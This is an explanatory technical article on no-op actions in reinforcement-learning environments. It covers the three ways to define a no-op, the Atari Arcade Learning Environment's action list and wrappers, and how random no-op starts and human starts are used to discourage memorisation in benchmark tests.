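# No-op actions in discrete reinforcement-learning environments

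## What a no-op action is and three ways to define it

In reinforcement learning, a no-op action (short for "no operation") is the action labeled "do nothing" in an agent's list of actions. Programmers write it as NOOP in code, and in formulas it often appears as ∅. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many standard test environments, from Atari video games to small grid mazes, give the agent a short, fixed list of actions that often includes a no-op. Researchers use no-ops to vary the opening of a game before they test an agent, and as a point of comparison when they measure how much an agent has disturbed its surroundings. Both uses require knowing which action does nothing. Sometimes this is obvious, but in other environments several actions have no effect, or none does,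 and it is then unclear whether the environment determines which action is the no-op or a designer has to choose it.

### Agents, environments and Markov decision processes

The usual vocabulary comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent is the learner that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state, a description of its current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single plays of a game, and the environment returns to a starting state after each one.

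A Markov decision process formalises this as a tuple (S, A, p, r, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and r gives the reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. Some accounts, such as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), leave γ out of the tuple and introduce it when they define what the agent should maximise. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

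The tuple does not mark any member of A as special. Sutton and Barto write that actions can be "any decisions we want to learn how to make", from the voltage on a motor to whether to have lunch. When the set is finite, programmers number its members. Gymnasium, a widely used software library for environments, represents a discrete action space as consecutive integers, starting at 0 by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Fundamental Spaces*, part of the library's documentation, a programmer sets the number of entries and can choose the first integer. The space has no field for recording that one of the actions does nothing.

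An action list does not have to include a no-op. The textbook's standard grid offers only north, south, east and west, and the grid example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers only up, down, left and right. A no-op is added because time in a Markov decision process advances only when the agent acts. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) assume that the agent takes some action at every stage, "(possibly a no-op)", so that stages correspond to ticks of a clock. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that if the agent has no action available at some moments, the modeller can add a default "no-action" without changing the decision problem.

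That holds when the agent had no choice anyway, but not when a "stay" action is added to a grid where the agent would otherwise have to move. Suppose one square in the middle of the grid gives a point for every step that ends there. Once on the square, an agent that can stay collects a point on every step, while an agent with only the four moves has to step off and come back, so it collects a point on every second step.

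### Three meanings of "doing nothing"

Under the no-input definition, the no-op is the action that sends no command to the environment, such as leaving a joystick at rest. One example is entry 0 of the Atari action list, which the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes as "No operation, do nothing". What sending no command does depends on where the designer draws the line between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto raise the question of where to draw this line in an exercise about driving, where the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Sending no command lets the car slow down if the actions are pedal movements, but if they are choices of destination, the car continues at full speed to the one already chosen.

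Under the no-change definition, the no-op is whichever action leaves the state unchanged, regardless of the command it sends, so p(s | s, a) = 1. A can-collecting robot in the same textbook chapter has such an action. Its state is its battery charge, high or low, and "wait" never changes that charge. People sometimes bring the robot a can while it waits, so an action that leaves the state unchanged can still affect reward.

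Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use the switched-off definition in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They assume a special no-op action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for that time step. This definition compares the no-op to a situation that the agent's ordinary choices never produce, and an agent that is off may still move. *Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions* (2016) gives its agents an "off" mode with its own transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of ending up in each place from each starting place. That matrix is the identity, in which everything stays put, only if being off means not moving. An agent that drifts with the current when its motor stops would have a different matrix.

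### A dish on a conveyor belt

The three definitions come apart in a very small environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid that they call Sushi, with a conveyor belt that moves a dish one square to the right after every agent action; a hungry human eats the dish if it reaches the end. A cut-down version is enough here. Let the agent stand on a row of three floor squares, A, B and C, with a wall at each end, next to the belt. Its actions are left, right and stay. The state is a pair: the agent's square and the position of the dish. From square A, with the dish either on the first square of the belt or already gone, the actions lead to these states:

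| Action | Next state from (A, dish on 1) | Next state from (A, dish eaten) |
|---|---|---|
| left (into the wall) | (A, dish on 2) | (A, dish eaten) |
| stay | (A, dish on 2) | (A, dish eaten) |
| right | (B, dish on 2) | (B, dish eaten) |

Under the no-input definition, "stay" is the no-op in every state because it is the only action that sends no movement command. Under the no-change definition, there is no no-op while the dish is on the belt, because the dish moves whatever the agent does. Once the human has eaten the dish, both "stay" and pushing against the wall are no-ops at square A, because neither changes the state.

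The switched-off definition depends on a fact that the table does not contain. If the belt has its own motor, it carries the dish to square 2 with the agent off, so "stay" has the right effect. If the agent's acting drives the belt, the dish remains on square 1 with the agent off, and no action on the list matches. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues plainly intend a belt that runs by itself, because they count its motion among the changes that would happen without the agent. That is a sensible reading, but it relies on knowledge about restaurants that the tuple does not contain.

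In Boutilier and colleagues' running example, a robot fetches coffee and mail in an office, and mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step wherever the robot is. They call such events exogenous. Modelers usually include exogenous events in the transition probabilities of every action, so the matrix for "move counterclockwise" covers both the robot's motion and the possible arrival of mail. Mail would arrive just as often if the robot did nothing.

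A similar distinction exists in bandit problems, where an agent chooses which of several arms to play, as on a row of slot machines. In a rested bandit, as *Multi-armed Bandits with Constrained Arms and Hidden States* (2017) explains, an arm keeps its state when the agent doesn't play it. In a restless bandit, every arm changes state at each time slot, including those the agent doesn't play.

### Existence, uniqueness and identification

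Three questions help show how far the environment determines which action counts as a no-op: whether an action that meets the definition exists in every state, whether there is only one, and whether an observer can identify it from the transition probabilities alone or only from a label.

Under the no-change definition, an environment can easily lack a no-op. On the textbook's five-by-five grid, a move off the edge leaves the agent where it is, with a one-point penalty, while two special squares on the top row send the agent elsewhere whatever it does. So eleven of the 25 squares have no action that preserves the state, ten have exactly one, and the four corners have two. The office robot has seven actions, none of them a designated no-op, and it can attempt any of them anywhere. Tidying the lab does nothing unless the robot is in the lab, and getting coffee does nothing unless it is in the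 coffee room. If we ignore mail and other outside events, every state has at least one action that leaves it unchanged, but no single action does this in all states.

Under the no-input definition, an environment has a no-op only if whoever writes the action list includes one. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation (2025)* uses ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom, with six buttons and therefore 64 combinations, one of which is pressing nothing. The researchers removed that combination, along with contradictory ones, such as turning left and right at once, and those that combined an attack with anything else. This left 18 actions. The game could still run with no button pressed, but the agent could no longer choose to press nothing.

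Even when an action list has a clearly labelled no-op, it may not be the only action that does nothing. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning (2025)* presents a grid game with 17 actions, including a NOOP that performs no action. The four movement actions have the same effect as NOOP when an obstacle such as a tree, water or a creature blocks the way, and so does the "do" action when the player faces a block they cannot interact with. *CLAW (2026)* looked for such cases in about 34,000 recorded transitions from Crafter, a survival game on a grid. It found commands other than the no-op that produced almost no visible change, and also true no-op commands followed by substantial visible change. These are changes in the picture, which need not match changes in the full state.

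No-ops are easiest to identify under the no-change definition, because anyone who has the transition probabilities can check whether p(s | s, a) equals 1. The result still depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state includes a clock, for example, no action leaves it unchanged. No-ops are harder to identify under the no-input definition, because if "stay" and a disconnected button have identical effects in every state, data about those effects can't show which of them sent no command.

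The obstacle for the switched-off definition is that an action's matrix can include the effects of outside events. Boutilier and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about timing, the combined matrix for an action is the product of the event's matrix and the action's own. In the belt example, let M be the matrix that moves the dish along. The combined matrix for "stay" is M whether an event moves the dish and the action changes nothing, or there is no event and the action itself moves the dish. A modeller can remove this ambiguity by listing events and actions separately, but must then specify which changes belong to the agent.

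### Why renumbering the actions changes nothing

For an agent that simply maximises reward, none of this matters. Define the Q-value Q(s, a) as the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. With r(s, a) for the expected immediate reward, these values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b),

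where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over all actions b. Now shuffle the numbers, so that the action that used to be number a becomes number g(a), with the same transitions and the same reward as before. Give each renumbered action its old Q-value. The equation still holds, because the maximum is taken over the same set of values and the largest of them does not depend on their order. For a finite process with γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so these are the correct Q-values for the renumbered process. The best action in each state is the old best action under a new number.

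Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general version, in which the renumbering may differ from state to state and the optimal policies before and after still correspond one to one. They apply it to a newspaper seller who must decide each day how many papers to order. If the forecast is 10 papers one day and 20 the next, and each may be off by one either way, the seller can order 9, 10 or 11 papers on the first day and 19, 20 or 21 on the second. They renumber the orders so that action 0 always means "order exactly the forecast". The problem has the same solutions as before, even though action 0 now means ordering 10 papers one day and 20 the next, which is not doing nothing in the ordinary sense.

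A no-op therefore matters only where some procedure refers to it by name or number. Such procedures are common. The reinforcement-learning toolkit garage includes a wrapper (a layer of code around an environment) that performs a number of no-ops whenever a game restarts, on the assumption that the no-op is action 0. If entries 0 and 3 of the Atari list, "do nothing" and "right", were swapped, the best way to play any game would stay the same, but the wrapper would open each game by pushing the joystick to the right. The Farama Foundation warns Gymnasium's users that some wrappers also rely on action 0 being the no-op. Penalties for side effects (disruptions that the agent's task does not require) can depend on the label more deeply, because some compare the agent's action with the no-op, which makes the choice of no-op part of the reward. Under those penalties, renumbering the actions is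 harmless only if the label ∅ stays with the same action.

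## 1977 to 2013: from the Atari joystick to action 0

Wrappers that treat action 0 as the no-op take that number from a list of joystick positions. The Atari 2600 console came out in 1977, and most of its games used the CX10, a joystick with a single button. A player can push the stick any distance in any direction, but Farebrother and Castro explain in *CALE* (2024) that its pins signal only nine positions, which combine left, centre or right with up, centre or down. With the button either up or pressed, the console can receive 9 × 2 = 18 inputs. Stella, which emulates the console on an ordinary computer, accepts the same 18.

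Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs on top of Stella. ALE passes the agent's action to the emulated console, returns the screen image, turns score changes into rewards and signals the end of the game. Its actions are those of the joystick. The table shows the number of each action, first with the button up and then with it pressed, using the list from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains ALE.

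| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 7, 15 | 2, 10 | 6, 14 |
| **Centre** | 4, 12 | 0 (NOOP), 1 (FIRE) | 3, 11 |
| **Down** | 9, 17 | 5, 13 | 8, 16 |

NOOP corresponds to a centred stick with the button up, so defining a no-op as no input has a physical basis. The console receives the same signal whether a player is waiting or nobody is touching the joystick. This state already existed on the console, and ALE exposed it as an action.

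The number 0 for the centred stick was a design choice, and the same position has a different number on the second controller. *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2017) numbers a second player's actions from 18 upwards, which makes the centred stick action 18 there. Some wrappers that rely on action 0 check its label first. In Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* includes a wrapper that stops with an error unless action 0 is labelled "NOOP". The garage library makes the same check. Both check only the label, not what the action does.

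Sending NOOP is also different from sending nothing. An Atari console runs the game at 60 frames a second whether or not anyone is holding the joystick, so walking away has the same effect as sending a stream of NOOPs. In ALE, the emulator computes what comes next only after the agent's program calls a function with one of the actions, so the game freezes if the program crashes. The result of applying the switched-off definition therefore depends on whether we imagine turning off the player or the program.

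The list also includes RESET, numbered 40, which flips the reset switch on the console. Most interfaces ignore it, and ALE restarts an episode with a separate command, so that an agent cannot restart a game by pressing buttons. The agent therefore controls only the joystick and its button, and the console's switches are part of the environment.

### Games played with a wheel

Pong and Breakout originally used a different controller, the paddle, which is a wheel that the player turns to slide a bat along one edge of the screen. A wheel has no centre to spring back to. ALE nevertheless gives these games the same action list and translates LEFT and RIGHT into turns of the wheel. Farebrother and Castro note that the size of each turn is fixed in the code. If w is the wheel's position and d is the size of a turn, the new position w′ is

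- w − d after any action that includes LEFT,
- w + d after any action that includes RIGHT,
- w after any other action,

as long as the wheel has not reached the end of its range. (Which direction counts as positive is arbitrary.) NOOP here means "leave the wheel where it is". After a LEFT, a NOOP puts a joystick back in the centre, but it keeps a wheel turned.

This no-op exists only because the designers made the actions relative. If they had instead divided the wheel's range into 18 positions and made each action move the wheel to one of them, no action would have left the wheel alone in every state. Action 5 would have done nothing when the wheel was at position 5, but would have turned it from any other position.

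According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), version 0.10.0 of September 2024 let programs set the strength of a turn in paddle games. Because of a fault, programs that called ALE directly without giving a strength got zero instead of the intended value, until a correction in February 2025. A turn of zero strength leaves the wheel where it is, so LEFT and RIGHT would have become no-ops. Programs that used ALE through Gymnasium were unaffected because Gymnasium always supplied the strength.

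In Pong, the bat's position after a NOOP (leaving the wheel alone) depends partly on actions the agent took much earlier. Bellemare and colleagues found that fully predicting the bat requires knowing the last 18 actions.

### Other actions that do what NOOP does

Few Atari games distinguish all 18 inputs at every moment. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, pulling the stick down does nothing, and neither does pressing the button while a shot is already in the air. Bellemare and colleagues used this to speed up a search program that plans by trying out actions in saved copies of the game. After trying every action from a state s, the program compared the resulting emulator states and kept only one action from each group with identical results. In symbols, if f(s, a) is the emulator state that follows action a, the duplicates of NOOP in s are all the actions a with

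f(s, a) = f(s, NOOP).

The emulator is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one trial per action is enough. The test requires no human judgement. It shows which actions are interchangeable with NOOP at a given moment, but not which of them sends no command. These actions can change during play. In Beam Rider, for example, FIRE is interchangeable with NOOP only while a shot is in the air.

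ALE also offers a shorter list for each game, the minimal action set, which someone has to draw up. Bellemare and colleagues call it the set of actions needed to play a game. In their manual, Machado and colleagues first describe it as containing only actions that have some effect on the game, and later as the actions "judged 'minimal'" to play it. An action may have an effect without being needed. Taken literally, the manual's first description would also exclude NOOP from any game in which it has no effect, yet NOOP stays on the list. Without it, an agent could wait only by sending some other command.

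Breakout and Pong show how much judgement goes into choosing a minimal action set. Both games use a wheel and a button, which allow six combinations (left, right or no turn, with the button up or pressed). Pong's minimal set has six actions, but Breakout's has four (NOOP, FIRE, RIGHT and LEFT). Breakout's set leaves out turning left while pressing the button, although this would serve the ball and move the bat in one step. The maintainers also had to correct Pong's set in 2017.

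In many Atari games, though not in Atari games generally, most of the 18 actions have no effect. *Atari*, a documentation page for Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium, gives this as the reason for the smaller lists. Farebrother and Castro list the sizes of the minimal sets for 60 games, and exactly half of these sets contain all 18 actions. The smallest sets, for Freeway and Skiing, contain three. A game's minimal set may also change with its mode or difficulty setting.

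Dropping actions can change the numbers of those that remain. On the full list RIGHT is 3 and LEFT is 4, but on Breakout's list they are 2 and 3. A program that sends action 3 to move the paddle right would move it left after switching to the shorter list. NOOP remains 0 because it comes first on the full list and the designers keep it on the shorter ones, so wrappers can rely on that number across games.

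Bellemare and colleagues used all 18 actions in their published results. Other versions of the software made the shorter list the default, as Farebrother's lecture slides, *Arcade Learning Environment*, show in comparing ALE with DeepMind's Xitari and OpenAI's atari-py. In February 2022, ALE's maintainers switched their own Gym environments to the shorter list to match the settings in most published work. In Breakout, an agent that acts at random on the full list picks an action that neither moves the bat nor presses the button (NOOP, UP or DOWN) three times in 18, while on the short list it picks NOOP one time in four.

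### What happens in the game during a NOOP

In most games, play continues during a NOOP. Enemies move, and in Seaquest the player's submarine keeps using up its air. A NOOP on a title screen may also change the game's hidden state without changing the picture. Many Atari games produced random numbers from a fixed starting value, and Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers commonly drew a new number on every frame, including title-screen frames. The time a person took to start playing therefore changed the game that followed. This effect is relevant to the later practice of starting tests with random runs of no-ops.

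The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games in which the screen stays frozen until the agent sends the right input. Until then, the agent receives no reward and the episode does not end.

| Game | Input that starts it | Needed again after a lost life? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | any movement of the stick | yes |
| Bowling | FIRE | yes |
| Breakout | FIRE | yes |
| Donkey Kong | FIRE | no |
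| Human Cannonball | FIRE | yes |
| Space War | FIRE or UP | yes |
| Tennis | FIRE | yes |
| Tron Deadly Discs | any action | no |

For Tron Deadly Discs, "any action" in this table must mean any action except NOOP, even though NOOP is an action in the code, because otherwise the game would never wait. While these games wait, NOOP meets the no-change definition if the state is the picture on the screen. If the state includes the console's memory, NOOP meets the definition only in games that do not count frames or draw random numbers in the background.

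Bellemare and colleagues compared their learning agents with simpler ones, including 18 that each repeated a single action for a whole episode. The one that repeated NOOP did better than all the learning agents in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, because it never lost points by playing. An agent in Tennis could go forever without serving, so ALE lets researchers end an episode after a set number of frames. Bellemare and colleagues set the limit at 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. DQN, a later program that estimates Q-values with a neural network, also did worse in Tennis than an agent that never served, which would have scored zero. DQN averaged −23.9 after 200 million frames of training, according to results that Farebrother reproduces from a study by Machado and colleagues.

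ALE can also make some opening moves itself. Its "use_starting_actions" setting was optional until version 0.5.0, released in June 2015, and has been permanently on since. Judging by its name, the setting makes ALE play certain inputs before the agent takes control, so in games that have such inputs, the agent's first state already reflects moves a programmer chose.

### How long one no-op lasts

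An Atari game reads the joystick every frame, but most agents choose actions less often. With frame skipping, which Machado and colleagues trace to work by Naddaf in 2010, the software repeats each chosen action for k frames before the agent chooses again. One no-op then keeps the joystick centred for k frames, or k/60 of a second at 60 frames a second.

Bellemare and colleagues used k = 5, so each no-op lasted a twelfth of a second. Many later researchers used k = 4, which shortens it to a fifteenth. Some Gym environments draw k at random from 2, 3 and 4 at every step, so one no-op can last twice as long as the next. The length also depends on the television standard. Farebrother points out that European versions of the games run at 50 frames a second, so a no-op with k = 5 lasts a tenth of a second.

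Dividing the frames into actions differently does not affect the game. Five no-ops at k = 4 and four no-ops at k = 5 both keep the stick centred for 20 frames and leave the game in the same state. Readers can therefore tell little about how long an agent waited from a count of no-ops unless the researcher also reports k. Machado and colleagues therefore treat the time scale as part of the agent's design and recommend counting frames when comparing how much training agents have had.

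Frame skipping can also affect whether an action seems to do anything. The bat in Pong moves only on every other frame. With k = 1, LEFT and NOOP can produce the same next frame, even though the frame after that would differ. With k = 4, the bat has at least one chance to move before the agent sees the screen again.

### How far the stick must move

The CX10 has a small zone around the centre in which the stick can move without any pin reporting it. The 18-action list conceals this zone, because an agent that chooses from the list can only put the stick fully in one of the nine positions. Farebrother and Castro brought it back into view in 2024 with a continuous version of ALE, in which the agent chooses three numbers: r, how far to push the stick, from 0 to 1; θ, the direction, from −π to π; and b, for the button, from 0 to 1. The emulator still accepts only the 18 inputs, so the software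 has to convert. It first computes the stick's displacement along each axis,

x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ,

and then compares the displacements and the button value with a threshold τ. In the intended scheme, the stick counts as moved along an axis when the displacement in either direction exceeds τ, and the button counts as pressed when b exceeds τ. NOOP thus covers every action for which |x|, |y| and b are all at most τ.

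The same stick position can therefore produce different actions depending on τ. Farebrother and Castro give the example r = 0.61 and θ = 2.53, which puts the stick at about x = −0.50 and y = 0.35. With the button up, this is UPLEFT if τ is 0.3, LEFT if τ is 0.4, and NOOP if τ is 0.6. A high threshold makes some inputs impossible. When the agent pushes the stick all the way along a diagonal, x and y reach only 1/√2, or about 0.71, in magnitude, so at τ = 0.9 the agent can't select any of the four diagonal directions.

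The threshold also determines how often an agent does nothing by accident. If an agent picks r, θ and b uniformly at random, the chance that the stick counts as centred is (4/π) ln(1 + √2) τ, or about 1.12τ, for thresholds up to 0.71. The button counts as up with probability τ, so the chance of a NOOP is about 1.12τ². This is about 1% at τ = 0.1 and 28% at τ = 0.5, compared with 1 in 18, or about 6%, for a random choice from the full discrete list. At τ = 0.9, where a slightly different formula applies, the chance of a NOOP is about 86%.

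In Farebrother and Castro's experiments, higher thresholds led to lower scores, and they settled on τ = 0.5. Their main learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, starts with its average action in the middle of each range, at r = 0.5, θ = 0 and b = 0.5. This is exactly on the boundary between NOOP and RIGHT, and between leaving the button up and pressing it. They report that this biased the agent towards RIGHT.

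The continuous version cannot use minimal action sets, but Farebrother and Castro found no clear pattern of its agents doing worse in games where those sets are small. Compared with DQN, the continuous agent did better in Bowling, about as well in Pong and worse in Space Invaders, all of which have six actions in their minimal sets. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the action list.

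The neutral zone is easy to program incorrectly. The code printed in the Farama Foundation's notes for version 0.10.0 treats x as "left" whenever it is below τ, although the intended scheme requires x to be below −τ, and it treats y the same way. Read literally, that code interprets a stick at rest, with x and y both zero, as a push down and to the left. In May 2026, version 0.12.0 corrected how the software maps the two axes, after a contributor reported that moving down and left produced the wrong action.

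## 2013 to 2015: starting each game with a random number of no-ops

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so a game that starts in the same state and receives the same actions always unfolds in the same way. An agent can therefore do well by repeating one good sequence of actions without using the screen. The Farama Foundation warns ALE's users that memorising such a sequence can be enough to match the best results in the field. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers began to guard against this by varying how test games started. The simplest method was to send a random number of no-ops before the agent took control.

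Good sequences can be easy to find. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program for Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The program copied the game at every frame and tried each of the five actions, following one line of play as far as it would go before backing up. The paper concludes that an agent could easily learn to score between 32 and 36 in a standard four-life game this way. Others had already used the technique on Atari games under the name "the Brute".

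Some newer games vary without added randomness. *DSLE* (2026) is a learning environment based on boss fights in the action game Dark Souls. Its developers started ten fights from the same saved state and repeated the same cycle of attacks, movements and rolls in each. The fights began to differ at step 12 and ended after 134 to 200 steps.

### The player's delay

Determinism caused little trouble when people played Atari games, because many games varied with how long the player waited on the title screen. Hausknecht and Stone add that other games took their randomness from the player's actions. They mention Adventure, where a bat steals objects and hides them around the world, and River Raid, where randomness makes enemy movements harder to predict. A program can start on exactly the same frame every time, which a person can hardly do, so a random number of no-ops is added to imitate the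 person's delay.

The Atari 2600 console is deterministic by design, and random no-ops depart from that design, as Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. But many of the games' programmers counted on players to start at unpredictable moments, and in those games random no-ops restore some of the variation that a human player would have supplied.

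### Hausknecht and Stone's experiment

Hausknecht and Stone tested whether random no-ops disrupt memorisation. They used two agents from earlier work, both produced by NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks by keeping and modifying the ones that score best. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games. Randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games but took a random action with probability 0.005. It scored lower than memorizing-NEAT but tolerated randomness better. Hausknecht and Stone wanted a kind of randomness that would lower memorizing-NEAT's scores but not randomized-NEAT's.

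They ran both agents on the 61 games ALE then supported. To combine results from games with very different scoring, they converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from that game's average. ALE already had an option to begin each game with between 0 and 499 no-ops, with every number equally likely. At one frame per no-op, the longest wait is 8.3 seconds and the average is a little over four.

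With random no-ops, memorizing-NEAT's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero both times. A deterministic agent in a deterministic game always gets the same score, so any change must come from the no-ops. Hausknecht and Stone conclude that the no-ops put the agent in an unfamiliar state in all 61 games, although the two zeros in Pitfall don't show whether this happened there.

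The no-ops also hurt randomized-NEAT badly, and Hausknecht and Stone wrote that the method might be "too harsh". They don't explain why the no-ops hurt it so much. One possible reason is that enemies keep moving during a NOOP, so an agent that has stood still for eight seconds may already be in danger when it takes control. Another is that randomized-NEAT had evolved with random actions, which may have prepared it poorly for random starts.

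Hausknecht and Stone also tried adding randomness throughout the game. Taking a random action on each frame with probability 0.005 drastically cut memorizing-NEAT's scores. Repeating the agent's last action for an extra frame at random moments worked just as well and had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, so they preferred it. They note that this method doesn't affect an agent that only ever sends one action, such as NOOP. They presented the study at a 2015 workshop where, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), several ideas in the later revision of ALE's testing rules were first discussed.

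### The no-op start, step by step

When DeepMind's researchers tested the first version of DQN in 2013, they had it take a random action 5% of the time. For the 2015 version they kept the random actions and added a run of no-ops, much shorter than the one in ALE's option. A test game went like this:

1. The emulator resets the game.
2. The test program draws a whole number n from 0 to 30, with each number equally likely.
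3. The program sends NOOP n times, and the agent has no influence on these steps.
4. The agent takes control. At each decision it takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value with probability 0.95, and a random action with probability 0.05.
5. Play continues until the game ends or five minutes have passed.

The researchers averaged the scores of 30 such games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver followed the same procedure but averaged over 100 games. According to Castro, most software still defaults to a maximum of 30 no-ops.

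Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the no-op as an action that "does not affect the environment" and say its purpose is to give the agent different starting points. Read literally, the two statements conflict. If a NOOP left the complete state of the game unchanged, the agent would start from the same state after 30 of them as after none. The no-op start works only because the game keeps running during a NOOP, so a NOOP does not meet the no-change definition.

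Common wrappers differ slightly from this procedure. Stable-Baselines3 and OpenRL (2023), both libraries of learning algorithms, use nearly identical code for this step. They draw the number of no-ops from 1 to 30, so the agent never starts from the game's original first state. They send action 0 after checking its label. If the game ends during the no-ops, the wrapper restarts it and sends only the remaining no-ops.

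Readers can also lose track of how long each no-op lasts. In *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* (2017), the blogger yobibyte reads DQN's procedure as up to 30 frames of doing nothing. Van Hasselt and colleagues write only that the test program executes the no-op "up to 30 times", and their agent's own actions last four frames each. Thirty no-ops would last half a second at one frame each, or two seconds at four frames each.

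In Stable-Baselines3, the number of frames a no-op lasts depends on the order of the wrappers. The wrapper that sends the opening no-ops is inside the one that repeats actions, so each opening no-op lasts one frame. Another wrapper sends a single no-op after the player loses a life, and that no-op lasts four frames because this wrapper is outside the one that repeats actions. The library includes a warning to choose versions of the games that don't skip frames themselves. Newer versions repeat every action for four frames by default, which would make each opening no-op last four frames.

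For games with a FIRE action, Stable-Baselines3 has one more wrapper, which sends FIRE and then action 2 after the no-ops. In Breakout, with the short action list, this serves the ball and moves the bat to the right before the agent makes its first decision.

### How much variety the no-ops add

If an agent always takes the same action in the same situation, each starting state in a deterministic game leads to only one episode. Starting with 0 to 30 no-ops gives at most 31 starting states, and therefore at most 31 different episodes. The limit is 30 with 1 to 30 no-ops, and 500 with ALE's older option. Counting no-ops in four-frame actions spreads the 31 starts over two seconds but doesn't add more of them.

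A test rarely covers every start evenly. If starts are drawn at random, 30 games will include about 19 of the 31 possible starts on average, and 100 games will include about 30.

Some games may have far fewer than 31 different starts. Breakout and Tennis wait for FIRE, so their starts differ only if the console's memory keeps changing in the background. If it doesn't, all 31 starts are the same state.

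An agent that recognises the screen could also cancel out most of the variation by waiting. Suppose the program sends the opening no-ops in four-frame steps and the agent also acts every four frames. After n opening no-ops, the agent can send 30 − n of its own and always reach the same state, so it needs only one memorised sequence. If the opening no-ops last one frame each, the agent's four-frame no-ops can always bring the game to frame 27, 28, 29 or 30, so four memorised sequences are enough.

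Random actions during the test make memorisation much harder. Five minutes of play allows 4,500 decisions at four frames each, so an agent that acts at random 5% of the time makes about 225 random choices per game. It has about a 0.6% chance of getting through its first 100 decisions without one. Since Hausknecht and Stone found that a much lower rate could disrupt memorizing-NEAT, these random actions probably did more than the no-ops to prevent memorisation in the original DQN tests.

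Van Hasselt and colleagues later reduced this protection by lowering the rate to 0.1% when they tested a tuned version of their agent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses the same rate. At 0.1%, an agent has about a 90% chance of making its first 100 decisions without a random choice, so the variety of starting states matters much more.

### Human starts

Nair and colleagues proposed a more varied set of starting states in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They recorded a skilled person playing each game and began the agent's test games from points in the recordings. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a version with 100 starting points per game. Play lasted up to 30 minutes, including the time the person had already played, and only the points the agent scored counted.

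A no-op start only shows the agent what happens when the player briefly does nothing, whereas a human start may make the agent take over in a part of the game that its own style of play never reaches. Wang, Schaul and colleagues adopted human starts for this reason in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), arguing that an agent could do well after up to 30 no-ops just by remembering sequences of actions.

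The difference can be very large in individual games. Nair and colleagues report DQN's results as percentages on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

| Game | DQN, no-op starts | DQN, human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 42.7% | 7.1% |
| Amidar | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Asterix | 70.0% | −0.5% |
| Bank Heist | 57.7% | 24.8% |
| Atlantis | 451.8% | 477.8% |
| Assault | 246.2% | 685.2% |

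In Asterix, DQN scored 70% of the way from random to human play with no-op starts, but slightly worse than random with human starts. In Assault, it did much better with human starts. The time limit probably explains some of this, because no-op games stopped after five minutes and human-start games could last 30. A good agent in a game like Assault can keep collecting points for as long as it survives.

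The same problem affects van Hasselt and colleagues' summary figures. They compared DQN with Double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values, on 49 games. DQN's median score was 93.5% with no-op starts and 47.5% with human starts, while Double DQN's dropped from 114.7% to 88.4%. They took Double DQN's smaller drop as a sign that it had learned more general ways of playing. Comparing the two agents is informative, but the different time limits also affect the size of each drop.

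*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) provides a cleaner comparison for its own agents because it used a 30-minute limit. The Rainbow agent combines six improvements to DQN. The table gives median scores over 57 games for Rainbow and for versions of DQN with fewer changes, some taken from earlier publications.

| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
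| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
| Prioritized Double DQN | 140% | 128% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

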